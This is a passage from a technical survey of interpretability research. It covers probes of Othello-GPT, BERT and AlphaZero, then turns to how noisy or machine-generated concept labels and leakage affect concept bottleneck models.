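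*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reaches a similar verdict by comparing each probe with a "floor", the accuracy a classifier can reach from simple facts about the input. Here the floor is based on which player placed each disc and ignores later flips. For the labels black, white and empty, the floor is 80%, so the linear probe's 74% is no evidence that the network keeps track of flips. For the relative labels, the floor is 81% and the linear probe reached 99%, which covers 92% of the distance between the floor and a perfect score.

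### Which labels does the network use?

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so both teams also edited the activations. They chose a square, changed its recorded state, and checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until their non-linear probe output the new state. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" vector for that square at each layer. For flipped discs, the average number of wrong or missing moves fell from 2.72 without an edit to 0.12 with the non-linear method and 0.10 with the linear one. For erased discs, it fell from 2.73 to 0.11 and 0.02 respectively.

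These edits are good evidence that the network uses the board, but weaker evidence for one set of labels over the other. In any position, turning a black disc white also turns it from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse, so both methods are meant to make the same change. The linear edit is more informative because it uses one fixed "mine" vector for each square and layer, whichever player is to move. A "black" vector would have to reverse direction each turn.

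Other parts of the network also fit the relative labels. Attention heads bring in information from earlier moves, and Nanda and colleagues found some that attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. The network may use relative labels because one rule for legal moves then covers both players. An empty square is a legal move if a line from it passes through one or more "yours" discs and ends at a "mine" disc. With colour labels, the network would need a separate version of the rule for each player.

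*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) looked for such rules in individual neurons by predicting each neuron's activation with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is E2 mine?". Trees at most four questions deep explained over 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

The team then switched off the neurons whose trees matched a particular pattern of discs. For squares outside the centre of the board, the probability of a move that this pattern made legal fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore partly compute what their trees describe, although the network usually has other ways to identify the move. However, Singh and colleagues gave the trees only relative labels, along with the latest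 move and the discs it flipped. Trees that used disc colours and whose turn it was might have done nearly as well.

The relative labels are also incomplete. Nanda and colleagues found a direction for "flipped by the latest move", which describes a change to a square rather than its contents. Subtracting this direction for a square cut the errors in a similar editing test from 1.69 to 0.49. Late in the game, the network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so the network may use a shortcut.

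*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, a 2025 follow-up, trained larger and more varied language models, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello. It reports further evidence that such models learn the board.

Even the linear description comes in more than one form. Ordinary linear probes need 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels, and treat "C5 is mine" and "C5 is empty" as unrelated. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, instead learn one vector $r_s$ for each square, one vector $f_c$ for each label, and a linear map that turns the activations $h$ into a matrix $B(h)$. The score for label $c$ on square $s$ is

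$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B(h)\, f_c$$

With 52 numbers per square and two per label, this probe was 99% accurate and needed 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. Ordinary probes compressed to about the same size by a standard method were only 85% accurate. The vectors for the squares also reflected the layout of the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. It explained 24% when Lee and colleagues replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards.

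Another version, which combines a row vector, a column vector and a label vector, was also nearly perfect. Edits based on all three kinds of probe left almost no errors. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself uses the product form, and they note that an analyst has to know in advance what structure to look for.

### Three schemes for who did what to whom

Anyone who knows whose turn it is in Othello can convert the disc colours into "mine" and "yours" and back. Linguists' schemes for annotating sentences are harder to convert into one another, even when they describe the same facts.

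Semantic roles describe who did what to whom. In "John gave Mary a book", John is the agent, Mary the recipient and the book the theme. The annotation scheme PropBank uses numbered roles such as Arg0, which usually marks an agent-like participant whatever the verb. VerbNet has about 30 named roles, such as Agent and Instrument, and groups verbs into classes. FrameNet ties its roles to a type of situation, so a purchase has a Buyer, a Seller and Money.

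Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, used all three schemes to probe the multilingual version of BERT. The English data had about 11,300 sentences and 23,900 labelled participants, with the same sentences in every scheme. The probe received the verb and one participant and had to name the role. Its input for each word was a weighted average of that word's activations across the layers,

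$$\bar{e} = \gamma \sum_{l} s_l\, e^{l}, \qquad s_l > 0, \quad \sum_l s_l = 1$$

where $e^l$ is the word's activation vector at layer $l$ and $\gamma$ sets the overall scale. Training the probe also sets the weights $s_l$, and a large weight means that the probe relies on that layer. Kuznetsov and Gurevych learned separate weights for the verb and the participant, and compared them with the weights of simpler probes for grammar and word identity.

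| Scheme | English roles | English accuracy | Layers used for the English verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | 5 | 96% | those that also serve grammar |
| VerbNet | 23 | 94% | those that serve word identity, with some shift towards grammar |
| FrameNet | 189 | 92% | those that serve word identity |

For the participant, all three schemes pointed to the layers that handle grammar. For the verb, an analyst using PropBank labels would conclude that BERT handles semantic roles at the same depth as grammar, while one using FrameNet labels would conclude that an important part of this processing happens in lower layers. The accuracies differ by only four points and do not show this difference in depth.

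Knowing the name of a scheme is not enough to predict a probe's results. In the German data, the weights for PropBank verbs looked like those for VerbNet and FrameNet. The German PropBank labels came from an older FrameNet annotation that other researchers had converted into numbered roles, and the numbers stayed consistent within each type of situation. Kuznetsov and Gurevych think this led the probe to learn groups of verbs. The German results are less reliable because the data had only 5,500 labelled participants and accuracy was between 59% and 73%.

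The English results do not contradict one another. Predicting FrameNet labels such as "Buyer" and "Seller" requires information about the kind of event the verb describes, which PropBank's general numbered labels mostly don't require. Each set of weights is informative about its own labels, but none supports a general claim about where BERT encodes "semantic roles". The weights also show only which layers were useful to a probe, and the same information may be present in several layers.

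### Rival trees for the same sentence

Grammatical structure also has rival descriptions. A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to another word, its head. In a phrase such as "has chased", the head is "chased" in Universal Dependencies (UD) but "has" in a variant called Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD). In "from the room", UD attaches "from" to "room", and SUD does the reverse.

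Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, asked which scheme better fits BERT and an older model, ELMo, in 13 languages. They used a structural probe, a linear map $B$ trained so that distances between word vectors match distances in the tree:

$$\lVert B(h_u - h_v) \rVert^2 \approx d_T(u, v)$$

Here $d_T(u,v)$ is the number of links between words $u$ and $v$ in the tree. A second probe estimates each word's depth, and the two probes together produce a complete tree. The measure was the share of words attached to the correct head.

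UD was ahead by three percentage points at BERT's seventh layer and by four with a weighted average of all layers. Its lead exceeded ten points in the best layers for Italian and Japanese, but SUD was ahead in some layers for Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish. Kulmizev and colleagues describe these results as a preference for UD in most languages.

In their own checks, SUD trees were usually taller, with longer chains of links, and across languages the extra height correlated at 0.82 with UD's advantage. When they trained full parsers on top of BERT, which also adjusts BERT itself, the two schemes scored 89.9% and 89.6%. The probe's higher score for UD may therefore reflect how easily a linear map can reproduce shallow trees, and it is not good evidence that BERT treats "chased" rather than "has" as the head of the sentence.

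A network may also encode distinctions that a scheme leaves out. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on UD trees for 13 language models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They then measured the distance between the second subject and its verb in questions such as these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
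- What did she think he ate?

In UD, the two words are one link apart in all three questions. But the probe distance was shorter in the "think" version than in the "see" version, and longer in the "expect" version. This held at most layers in all 13 models. The differences were roughly 5% to 20% of the original distance.

Chen and Chin had predicted this pattern from phase theory, an account of grammar in which a sentence is built in separate blocks. They also replaced the activations of the first verb with those from another version of the question, while leaving the words "him" and "eat" unchanged. In eight of the 13 models, this changed the subject–verb distance and the distance between "what" and the subject in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. The experiment is good evidence that UD distances miss something in these models. It is weaker evidence for phase theory itself, because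 the prediction combines one effect that separates the words with another that brings them closer, and a different theory might predict the same pattern.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

Language models learn from human text, so it is unsurprising that linguists' categories partly fit them. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the program's network nevertheless encodes concepts that chess players use.

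They defined a concept as a function $c(x)$ that computes a number from a position $x$. A simple one is 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took some concepts from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote 116 others. For most concepts with a range of values, they fitted a linear probe to the activations $z_d(x)$ at layer $d$ by minimising

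$$\sum_x \big(w^\top z_d(x) + b - c(x)\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The last term keeps most of the weights at zero. The researchers repeated this at each of the network's 20 layers and at many points over a million training steps, with up to 100,000 positions from human games. They used the results for the raw input and the untrained network as baselines to see what training had added.

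McGrath and colleagues found that many concepts were hard to predict until about 32,000 training steps. Beyond that point in training, accuracy rose quickly over the first ten or so layers and then levelled off. They also predicted AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the difference between the two players' counts of each piece. After 128,000 steps, the weights given to the pieces were close to the values beginners learn, in which a queen is worth far more than a pawn.

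The fit was imperfect, and for some concepts it got worse during training, which a single score would not show. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's "material" score, which adds up the value of the pieces, became harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers. Stockfish's score for threats also became harder to predict late in training. This is better explained by AlphaZero's own evaluation moving away from Stockfish's formula than by AlphaZero losing basic chess knowledge while it got stronger.

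McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for such a capture because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search can stop partway through, so its network has to account for the captures still to come. Part of the probe's error comes from this difference in what the two programs' evaluations have to cover.

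A probe can also detect a concept that matters little to the network's output. "Imbalance", another part of Stockfish's formula, was predictable from AlphaZero's early layers but not from its last shared layer, and it had almost no weight in predicting AlphaZero's evaluation.

Accuracy levels off after layer 10, so the list of concepts could not show what happens in the second half of the network. The later layers may be choosing a move or computing something that no concept on the list describes. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into factors without labels, and most of the factors in later layers remained unexplained. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* argues that studying AlphaZero through human concepts limits what people can discover. It describes a search for concepts outside human chess knowledge, some of which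 the researchers taught to grandmasters.

### The network's own description or a convenient one

One reading of the Othello result is that "mine" and "yours" are the network's own variables, and "black" and "white" were a human preconception. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws this lesson, noting that a model's variables need not be the ones people expect. The other reading is that both sets of labels are valid coordinate systems, just as a point on a map can be described by x and y or by an angle and a distance, and linearity only makes one set of labels easier for an analyst to use.

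Nanda and colleagues give an example that favours the second reading. A hypothetical network that calculates gravity has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. An analyst who looks for distance will call the representation non-linear, while one who looks for squared distance will call it linear. Newton's law uses the square, so squared distance is at least as natural a choice.

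But linearity also affects how easily the network can use a variable, because every neuron and attention head begins by taking a weighted sum of the activations it receives. It can use a linearly readable variable immediately, whereas Othello-GPT would have to combine two variables to get a disc's colour. Together with the evidence from the attention heads and the fixed-vector edits, this makes "mine" and "yours" a better description of Othello-GPT than "black" and "white".

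The evidence narrows the choice to a family of descriptions, and the three labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" are only one of them. The variables "occupied" and "mine minus yours" hold the same information as the labels and are just as linear. The 192 separate directions and the product of squares and labels are also just as linear. The analyst has to choose among these descriptions based on simplicity or the purpose of the analysis.

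The case for a single correct description is weaker for language. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) found that across 32 models, how well a probe could extract syntax did not predict how well the model did on targeted grammar tests. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in language models and found that only 19% used methods that intervene on the model. A three-point lead for Universal Dependencies (UD) in a probing study is therefore little reason to think that a model uses UD.

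Rival descriptions are easier to compare on cases where they make different predictions. Chen and Chin created such cases by holding the UD distance constant, and Othello contains some naturally. When a player has no legal move, the opponent moves again, but the list of moves doesn't mark the pass. Nanda and colleagues labeled pieces "mine" or "yours" according to whether the move number was odd or even. After a single pass, those labels no longer match the player to move. Garg found that the model's top prediction was still legal 98.67% of the time after a pass, so the model is very unlikely to rely on odd and even move numbers alone. Training one probe on labels based on the move number and another on labels based on the player to move, then comparing them on positions after a single pass, would show which labels the activations follow.

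## Experiments on the quality of concept labels

After the concepts are chosen, someone still has to label which ones each example shows, and some of those labels will be wrong. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect of wrong labels by adding errors on purpose. They used the CUB birds and AwA2, which has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 85 yes-or-no attributes. Before training a concept bottleneck model, they flipped each concept label between "present" and "absent" with a fixed probability. Task accuracy in the table is the share of photographs for which the model names the right species or animal.

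| Labels flipped | CUB concept accuracy | CUB task accuracy | AwA2 concept accuracy | AwA2 task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 78.4% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 78.1% | 82.3% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 77.3% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 41.9% |

A concept accuracy of 85.4% on CUB is only about 5 percentage points above the baseline. About 20% of CUB's concept labels are "present", so a model that always predicted "absent" would score about 80%.

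These figures come from independent bottlenecks, whose two parts train separately. In contrast, a joint bottleneck still identified the right species 50.1% of the time with 40% of the CUB labels flipped, but its concept accuracy fell to 57.3%. Its concept scores probably carried information about the species directly, a problem called leakage. A developer who checked only task accuracy would prefer the joint model, even though marking every concept "absent" would describe the birds more accurately.

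### Why small errors add up

The CUB model predicts 112 concepts for each photograph. At 96.5% accuracy it gets about four wrong, and at 85.4% it gets about 16 wrong, which is enough to confuse two similar sparrow species.

The errors are also concentrated in the concepts that most influence the model's answers. Park and colleagues call a concept "susceptible" if its accuracy drops by more than the average when they add noise to the labels. About 23% of concepts are susceptible. With 40% of labels flipped, the model predicted these concepts correctly 39.6% of the time and the others 98.6% of the time. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most weight in the model's answer were all susceptible.

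Park and colleagues suggest that susceptible concepts are more ambiguous. A simpler explanation may be that a model trained on very noisy labels predicts "absent" for almost every concept, so its errors would mainly involve features that are present. This would fit the 23% figure, which is close to the share of concepts that a typical bird has.

Label errors also change the concept weights. With clean labels, the most important concepts for Le Conte's sparrow included "white upperparts" and "grey back". Flipping 20% of the labels mostly preserved the order of these concepts. At 40%, "grey back" had almost no weight and "orange upper tail" counted against the species, so the explanation for classifying a bird as a Le Conte's sparrow changed even though the photographs and vocabulary were the same.

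A short calculation shows why the change comes so late. Let $c$ be 1 if a concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and let $\tilde c$ be the label after a flip with probability $\gamma$. On average,

$$E[\tilde c \mid c] = (1-\gamma)\,c + \gamma\,(-c) = (1-2\gamma)\,c$$

If every bird of a species has a grey back, the species' average label for "grey back" falls from 1 to 0.6 at 20% noise and to 0.2 at 40%. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, and the average of 30 such labels typically varies by about 0.15 at 20% noise and 0.18 at 40%. At 40% noise, this chance variation is nearly as large as the real signal, so irrelevant concepts can end up with large weights.

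This is also why correcting concepts after training does not repair the model. A correction replaces a concept score, but the final layer still multiplies the corrected score by a weight learned from noisy labels. When Park and colleagues corrected every concept in every test photograph, species accuracy was 99.8% for a model trained on clean labels, 95.7% for one trained with 20% noise and 53.1% for one trained with 40%. Even with these corrections, the model trained with 40% noise was less accurate than the clean-label model without any.

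Fully correcting the effects of wrong concept labels requires changing the model's weights. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a way to approximate the results of retraining on corrected labels without actually retraining. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) instead changes the final layer so that it compares the whole list of concept scores with a typical list for each class. This makes an error in one heavily weighted concept less likely to determine the model's answer.

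### Labels from vision-language models

Labelling thousands of images by hand is expensive, so many recent bottleneck models get their labels from another AI model. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to label each CUB species with the standard vocabulary. Its labels matched the human ones only 21.8% of the time. (This figure probably leaves out concepts that both mark "absent", or it would be much higher.) Yet a bottleneck trained on ChatGPT's labels reached a task accuracy of 68.5%, compared with 57.7% for one trained on human labels with just 10% flipped at random.

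The likely reason is that ChatGPT labelled whole species, so every photograph of a species got the same labels. Even if many of those labels are false, their combination still distinguishes one species from another. The model can therefore identify the species correctly but give a false explanation.

*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) studies this gap between answers and reasons on CUB, Shapes3d and CelebA. Shapes3d contains computer-generated pictures of simple objects, and the task is to find red pills. In CelebA, the task is to predict a celebrity's gender from concepts such as hair colour and glasses. Every method had to use the dataset's own concept vocabulary, so differences in vocabulary could not explain the results.

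Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, labelled CUB much more accurately than Shapes3d. On CUB, 97% of the concepts it marked as present were correct, and it found 90% of those that were there. On Shapes3d, the figures were 18% and 64%. Debole and colleagues suspect that Shapes3d's synthetic pictures are too unlike the model's training data, since colours and simple shapes are not difficult concepts.

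They then trained bottlenecks on such labels and measured more than accuracy. To detect leakage, they sorted the $k$ concepts from least to most related to the answer. They trained one simple classifier on the true values of the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the model's scores for them, and compared the two:

$$\mathrm{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max\big(F_1^{\text{model}}(\ell) - F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell),\, 0\big)$$

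$F_1$ combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1, and $Z$ scales the result so that its maximum is 1. The background colour, for example, does not help predict whether an object is a red pill. If the model's background scores do predict this, they contain information about something other than the background.

Entanglement was measured by training a second model to predict the true concepts from the bottleneck's scores. Disentanglement is 1 if each score is useful for predicting only one concept, and 0 if each score is equally useful for predicting all of them.

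The follow-up, *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026), retested the same methods and added an $F_1$ score for the concepts. The leakage figures below come from the 2025 paper and the rest from the follow-up. The CLIP rows are for a model that learns to reproduce CLIP's similarity scores between each image and each concept's name.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Task $F_1$ | Concept $F_1$ | Leakage | Disentanglement |
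|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | Dataset | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| Shapes3d | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| CelebA | Dataset | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| CelebA | CLIP | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| CUB | Dataset | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| CUB | CLIP | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| CUB | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.61 |

On Shapes3d, the CLIP-based model identifies red pills almost perfectly, although its concept score is only 0.57. A model that always answered "absent" would score about 0.46 if the score averages the results for "present" and "absent", as the values suggest. On CelebA, the CLIP-based model outperforms the one trained on human labels, despite having much worse concepts.

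Low leakage doesn't guarantee good concepts either. The measure counts only information beyond what the true concepts contain, so the CLIP-based model for CUB gets a near-perfect 0.01 even though its concepts are the worst in the table. Human labels don't prevent leakage, which is 0.41 for CelebA even with them.

Machine labels can also be least reliable for the concepts that matter most to an explanation. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) checked automatic labels for photographs of hazelnuts, some of them damaged. The labels were 93% accurate overall, but precision was 0.99 for concepts describing normal nuts and 0.71 for those describing defects. The way photographs are presented to the model also affects the labels. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), a multimodal model matched CUB's labels 74.0% of the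 time when given one photograph per question and 69.5% when given a grid of them.

### Adding a few human labels

The 2026 follow-up by Debole and colleagues also tests a compromise. CLIP may judge "red" badly when asked directly and still place pictures of red objects near one another in its internal space. The method therefore takes a few images with human labels and spreads those labels to nearby images. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value from similar examples and reports how uncertain the prediction is. The similarity of two images with positions $z$ and $z'$ is

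$$K(z, z') = \alpha^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z' \rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the scale of the predictions and $\rho$ sets how far a label's influence reaches. The researchers started with 40 labelled images and added 60 at a time up to 340, using the model's uncertainty to decide which concepts people should label.

With human labels for 340 images, or 0.71% of the Shapes3d training set, the concept score rose from 0.57 to 0.91. Much of this gain comes from the labels, because an ordinary bottleneck trained on 340 labelled images reached 0.77. On CUB with CLIP, the new method scored 0.82, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary bottleneck. With DINO, another image model, a plain linear probe matched or beat the Gaussian process on CelebA and on a skin lesion dataset.

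The approach looks promising when careful labels are available for a small sample. But it depends on those labels being correct, so if annotators consistently miss a feature, the method will repeat that mistake across the whole dataset.

### Remedies for noisy labels

Two other remedies change how the model learns. Sharpness-aware training, which Park and colleagues use, looks for weights $w$ that still work after a small change $\varepsilon$:

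$$\min_w \max_{\lVert \varepsilon \rVert \le \rho} L(w + \varepsilon)$$

Here $L$ is the training error and $\rho$ limits the size of the change. Such weights are meant to depend less on individual wrong labels.

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method for training language models on human preferences. The model samples its own answer for each concept, and training changes the model only if that answer differs from the label. The method assumes that the label is better than the model's answer, which is weaker than assuming that the label is correct.

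Correcting the most uncertain concepts first leaves the training as it is. The user starts with concepts whose scores are closest to 0.5.

| Remedy on CUB | Errors in the training labels | Task accuracy without it | Task accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness-aware training | None added | 74.3% | 79.0% |
| Sharpness-aware training | 20% flipped | 50.3% | 54.2% |
| Sharpness-aware training | 40% flipped | 4.0% | 5.0% |
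| Preference-based training | None added | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| Preference-based training | More flips where labellers were less sure | 73.3% | 79.3% |
| Five most uncertain concepts corrected | 20% flipped | 50.3% | 71.2% |
| Five most uncertain concepts corrected | 40% flipped | 4.0% | 6.9% |

On CUB, sharpness-aware training added about as much with clean labels (4.7 points) as with 30% of them flipped (5.2 points), so it seems to improve training in general more than it corrects for wrong labels on this dataset. On AwA2, it added 1.3 points with clean labels and 4.7 points with 40% flipped.

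The theory behind preference-based training is weaker than its experimental results. If the model gives a label the probability $p$, the update to the score has size $1-p$ in ordinary training and $(1-p)^2$ in preference-based training. Penaloza and colleagues prove that noise distorts the preference-based update less, but this follows simply from the update being smaller. Suppose the model gives the true label a probability of 0.9. A correct label then produces an update of 0.1 in ordinary training and 0.01 in preference-based training, while a flipped label produces updates of 0.9 and 0.81. Flipped labels therefore have more influence relative to correct ones in preference-based training (81 times as much, compared with 9 times in ordinary training).

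Smaller concept updates also increase the task's influence on a joint model, so leakage could explain part of the gain in task accuracy. Leakage is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because concept AUC also rose, from 0.876 to 0.913 in the test based on labellers' confidence.

At moderate noise, correcting the five most uncertain concepts raised accuracy to 71.2%, while correcting five random concepts raised it only to 56.2%. These experiments assume that every correction is right. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) simulates users who answer wrongly 20% of the time. On CUB, a version of its model that allows for mistaken answers reached an AUC of 93.7%, while the other models reached at most 84.0%.

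### How real annotators disagree

Random flips are unusually easy to remove. With 30 photographs per species and 20% of labels flipped, a majority vote within each species would leave fewer than one label in 1,000 wrong. A vote often fails to remove real mistakes because several people make the same one. Park and colleagues also tried flips confined to related concepts, such as wing colours, and found similar damage, but those errors were still random within each group. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports that CUB's species-level labels match the labels of individual photographs only 82–84% of the time, so the data were not clean even before labels were flipped.

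In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 online participants to each describe two CUB birds on all 28 groups of concepts. Participants could express uncertainty by dividing 100 points among the options in a group, for example 70 for a dagger-shaped beak and 30 for a pointed one. They tended to give too few points to unlikely options and too many to likely ones, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. In some photographs, the feature in question was hidden, so even an expert could only guess.

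Bottleneck models handled uncertain answers poorly, and some uncertain corrections turned a right prediction into a wrong one. Training on uncertain labels only partly solved the problem. The original CUB labellers had only said whether they were "guessing", "probably" right or "definitely" right, and the number that researchers substituted for "probably" could change accuracy dramatically.

Even expert dermatologists disagree about what they see in images. *Exploring Small-Diameter Melanomas* compared six dermatologists' assessments of images with those of a seventh, who had over 20 years of experience. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For "atypical pigment network", a warning sign of melanoma, four of the six scored between 0.41 and 0.60 and two scored lower. The medical students who labelled images for *Issues in Melanoma Detection*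 also had trouble with "atypical network", because each had a different idea of what it looked like.

Differences between annotators can change a model's answer. The model in *LENS-GRF* (2026) grades acne from the spots that a dermatologist has marked on photographs. One doctor marked an average of 21.9 spots per photograph and another 13.0. When the same model received different doctors' marks for the same 148 people, its grades agreed for only 49% to 66% of them, depending on the pair of doctors.

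*SkinCon* (2023) introduced a set of skin photographs labeled with 48 concepts chosen by dermatologists, and reports that independent dermatologists agreed with 94% of the labels. That figure can hide disagreement about rare concepts, because 26 of the concepts appear in at most 50 of the 3,230 photographs in the main part of the set, and it is easy to agree that a rare concept is absent.

In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) compared SkinCon's labels for photographs of light and dark skin with the same disease. For erythema, or reddening, the odds of a "present" label on dark skin were 0.17 times those on light skin. At that ratio, if annotators marked erythema in half the photographs of light skin, they would mark it in about 15% of those of dark skin. Two concepts unrelated to colour showed no clear difference. A model trained on the labels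 reproduced the pattern on new photographs, with an odds ratio of 0.25, although it was never given the patients' skin type.

Li and colleagues then looked for photographs where SkinCon marks erythema as absent but a separate caption, checked by dermatologists, mentions it. Three standard methods for finding label errors did worse than ranking photographs by how common erythema is in the patient's disease. The model's uncertainty had an AUC of 0.48, no better than chance. This is a serious problem for the strategy of correcting uncertain concepts first, because a model that has learned to overlook redness on dark skin can predict with high confidence that it is absent. One error detector was also about three to four times as likely to flag a "present" label for erythema on dark skin as on light skin. Deleting the labels it flagged would therefore remove more of the few "present" labels on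 dark skin.

One response to disagreement among annotators is to keep it instead of reducing it to a single label. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that lasting disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity, and that models should learn the full distribution of answers. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) trains a model to predict how much annotators disagree. When the model was trained on records of disagreement, its predictions correlated with the actual disagreement at 0.785, compared with 0.356 for a baseline trained without those records.

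This approach needs several labels per example and can't reveal mistakes that all the annotators make. Li and colleagues could not confirm that SkinCon's annotators had missed erythema more often on dark skin, partly because the dermatologists who checked the captions had seen the same photographs and may have missed the same signs.

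## Audits of what concept bottleneck models really use

A concept bottleneck model's scores can mean something other than what their names suggest, even when the concept labels are correct. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using data that contained no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were absent from every image and gave no clue to the answer, yet the model's accuracy was 69% instead of the expected 50%.

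The extra information was in the concept scores, which the model passes on as numbers between 0 and 1 rather than as yes or no. Scores of 0.001 and 0.01 both mean "not a 4", but the second half of the model can use the difference. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues finished training the concept half before they introduced the odd-or-even task, so this leakage was a by-product of ordinary concept training.

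Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, ran a close variant of the experiment. Accuracy was 67.3% with the original scores and 50.5% when they rounded each score to 0 or 1. They also give a simpler example, in which points on a plane form four clusters and the only concept is "above the line". The line is at height 0. If the score is the usual S-shaped function of a point's height, the clusters look like this:

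| Height of cluster | True concept | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | below | 0.12 | A |
| −1 | below | 0.27 | B |
| 1 | above | 0.73 | A |
| 2 | above | 0.88 | B |

Knowing only whether a point is above the line doesn't help predict its class, because each side contains both classes in equal proportion. The score, however, separates all four clusters. A classifier was right 85.6% of the time with such scores and 49.5% with rounded ones. Someone who saw only the first figure would wrongly conclude that being above the line is a good guide to the class.

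Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. In another of their examples, one class consists of points for which nobody could determine the concept, so an uncertain score helps identify that class. Rounding cut accuracy from 99.7% to 51.9%. Lockhart and colleagues recovered most of the loss by running the concept model many times with random units switched off, rounding each result and averaging. This raised accuracy to 95.2%, while accuracy on the impossible digit task stayed at 50.2%.

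### How leakage misleads

Leakage gets worse when the vocabulary lacks a concept that the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues created a task with three independent yes-or-no concepts, in which the answer is "yes" if at least two are present. They gave a jointly trained bottleneck only the first two. When exactly one of these is present, the answer depends on the third, so perfect knowledge of the first two allows an AUC of at most 0.875, but the model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the true concepts were unrelated to it.

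A user reading "first concept present, second absent" could not explain this model's answer. The weights were also misleading because they made the first concept look more important than it was in the rule that generated the data.

In some recent designs, the choice of concepts hardly matters at all. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, built bottlenecks for ImageNet100, a set of 100 object classes, with random strings such as "yeoxs" or terms from Roman law as the vocabulary. Accuracy was still above 85%. These models compute the concept scores from the image features $h(x)$ with one matrix, $W_c$, and the class scores from the concept scores with another, $W_f$:

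$$\hat{y} = W_f W_c\, h(x) = W h(x)$$

The product of two matrices is a single matrix, so the model can act as an ordinary linear classifier. If there are enough independent concept directions to preserve the image features, a suitable $W_f$ can produce any $W$, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step to the concept half of the model, which makes accuracy depend on the vocabulary. Even with a relevant vocabulary, the concepts can still leak information, as the earlier examples show.

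### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, introduced a measure that *CBM-Bench* (2026), a recent benchmark, has adopted. For a true concept $c_i$, its score $\hat{c}_i$ and the answer $y$, concepts-task leakage is
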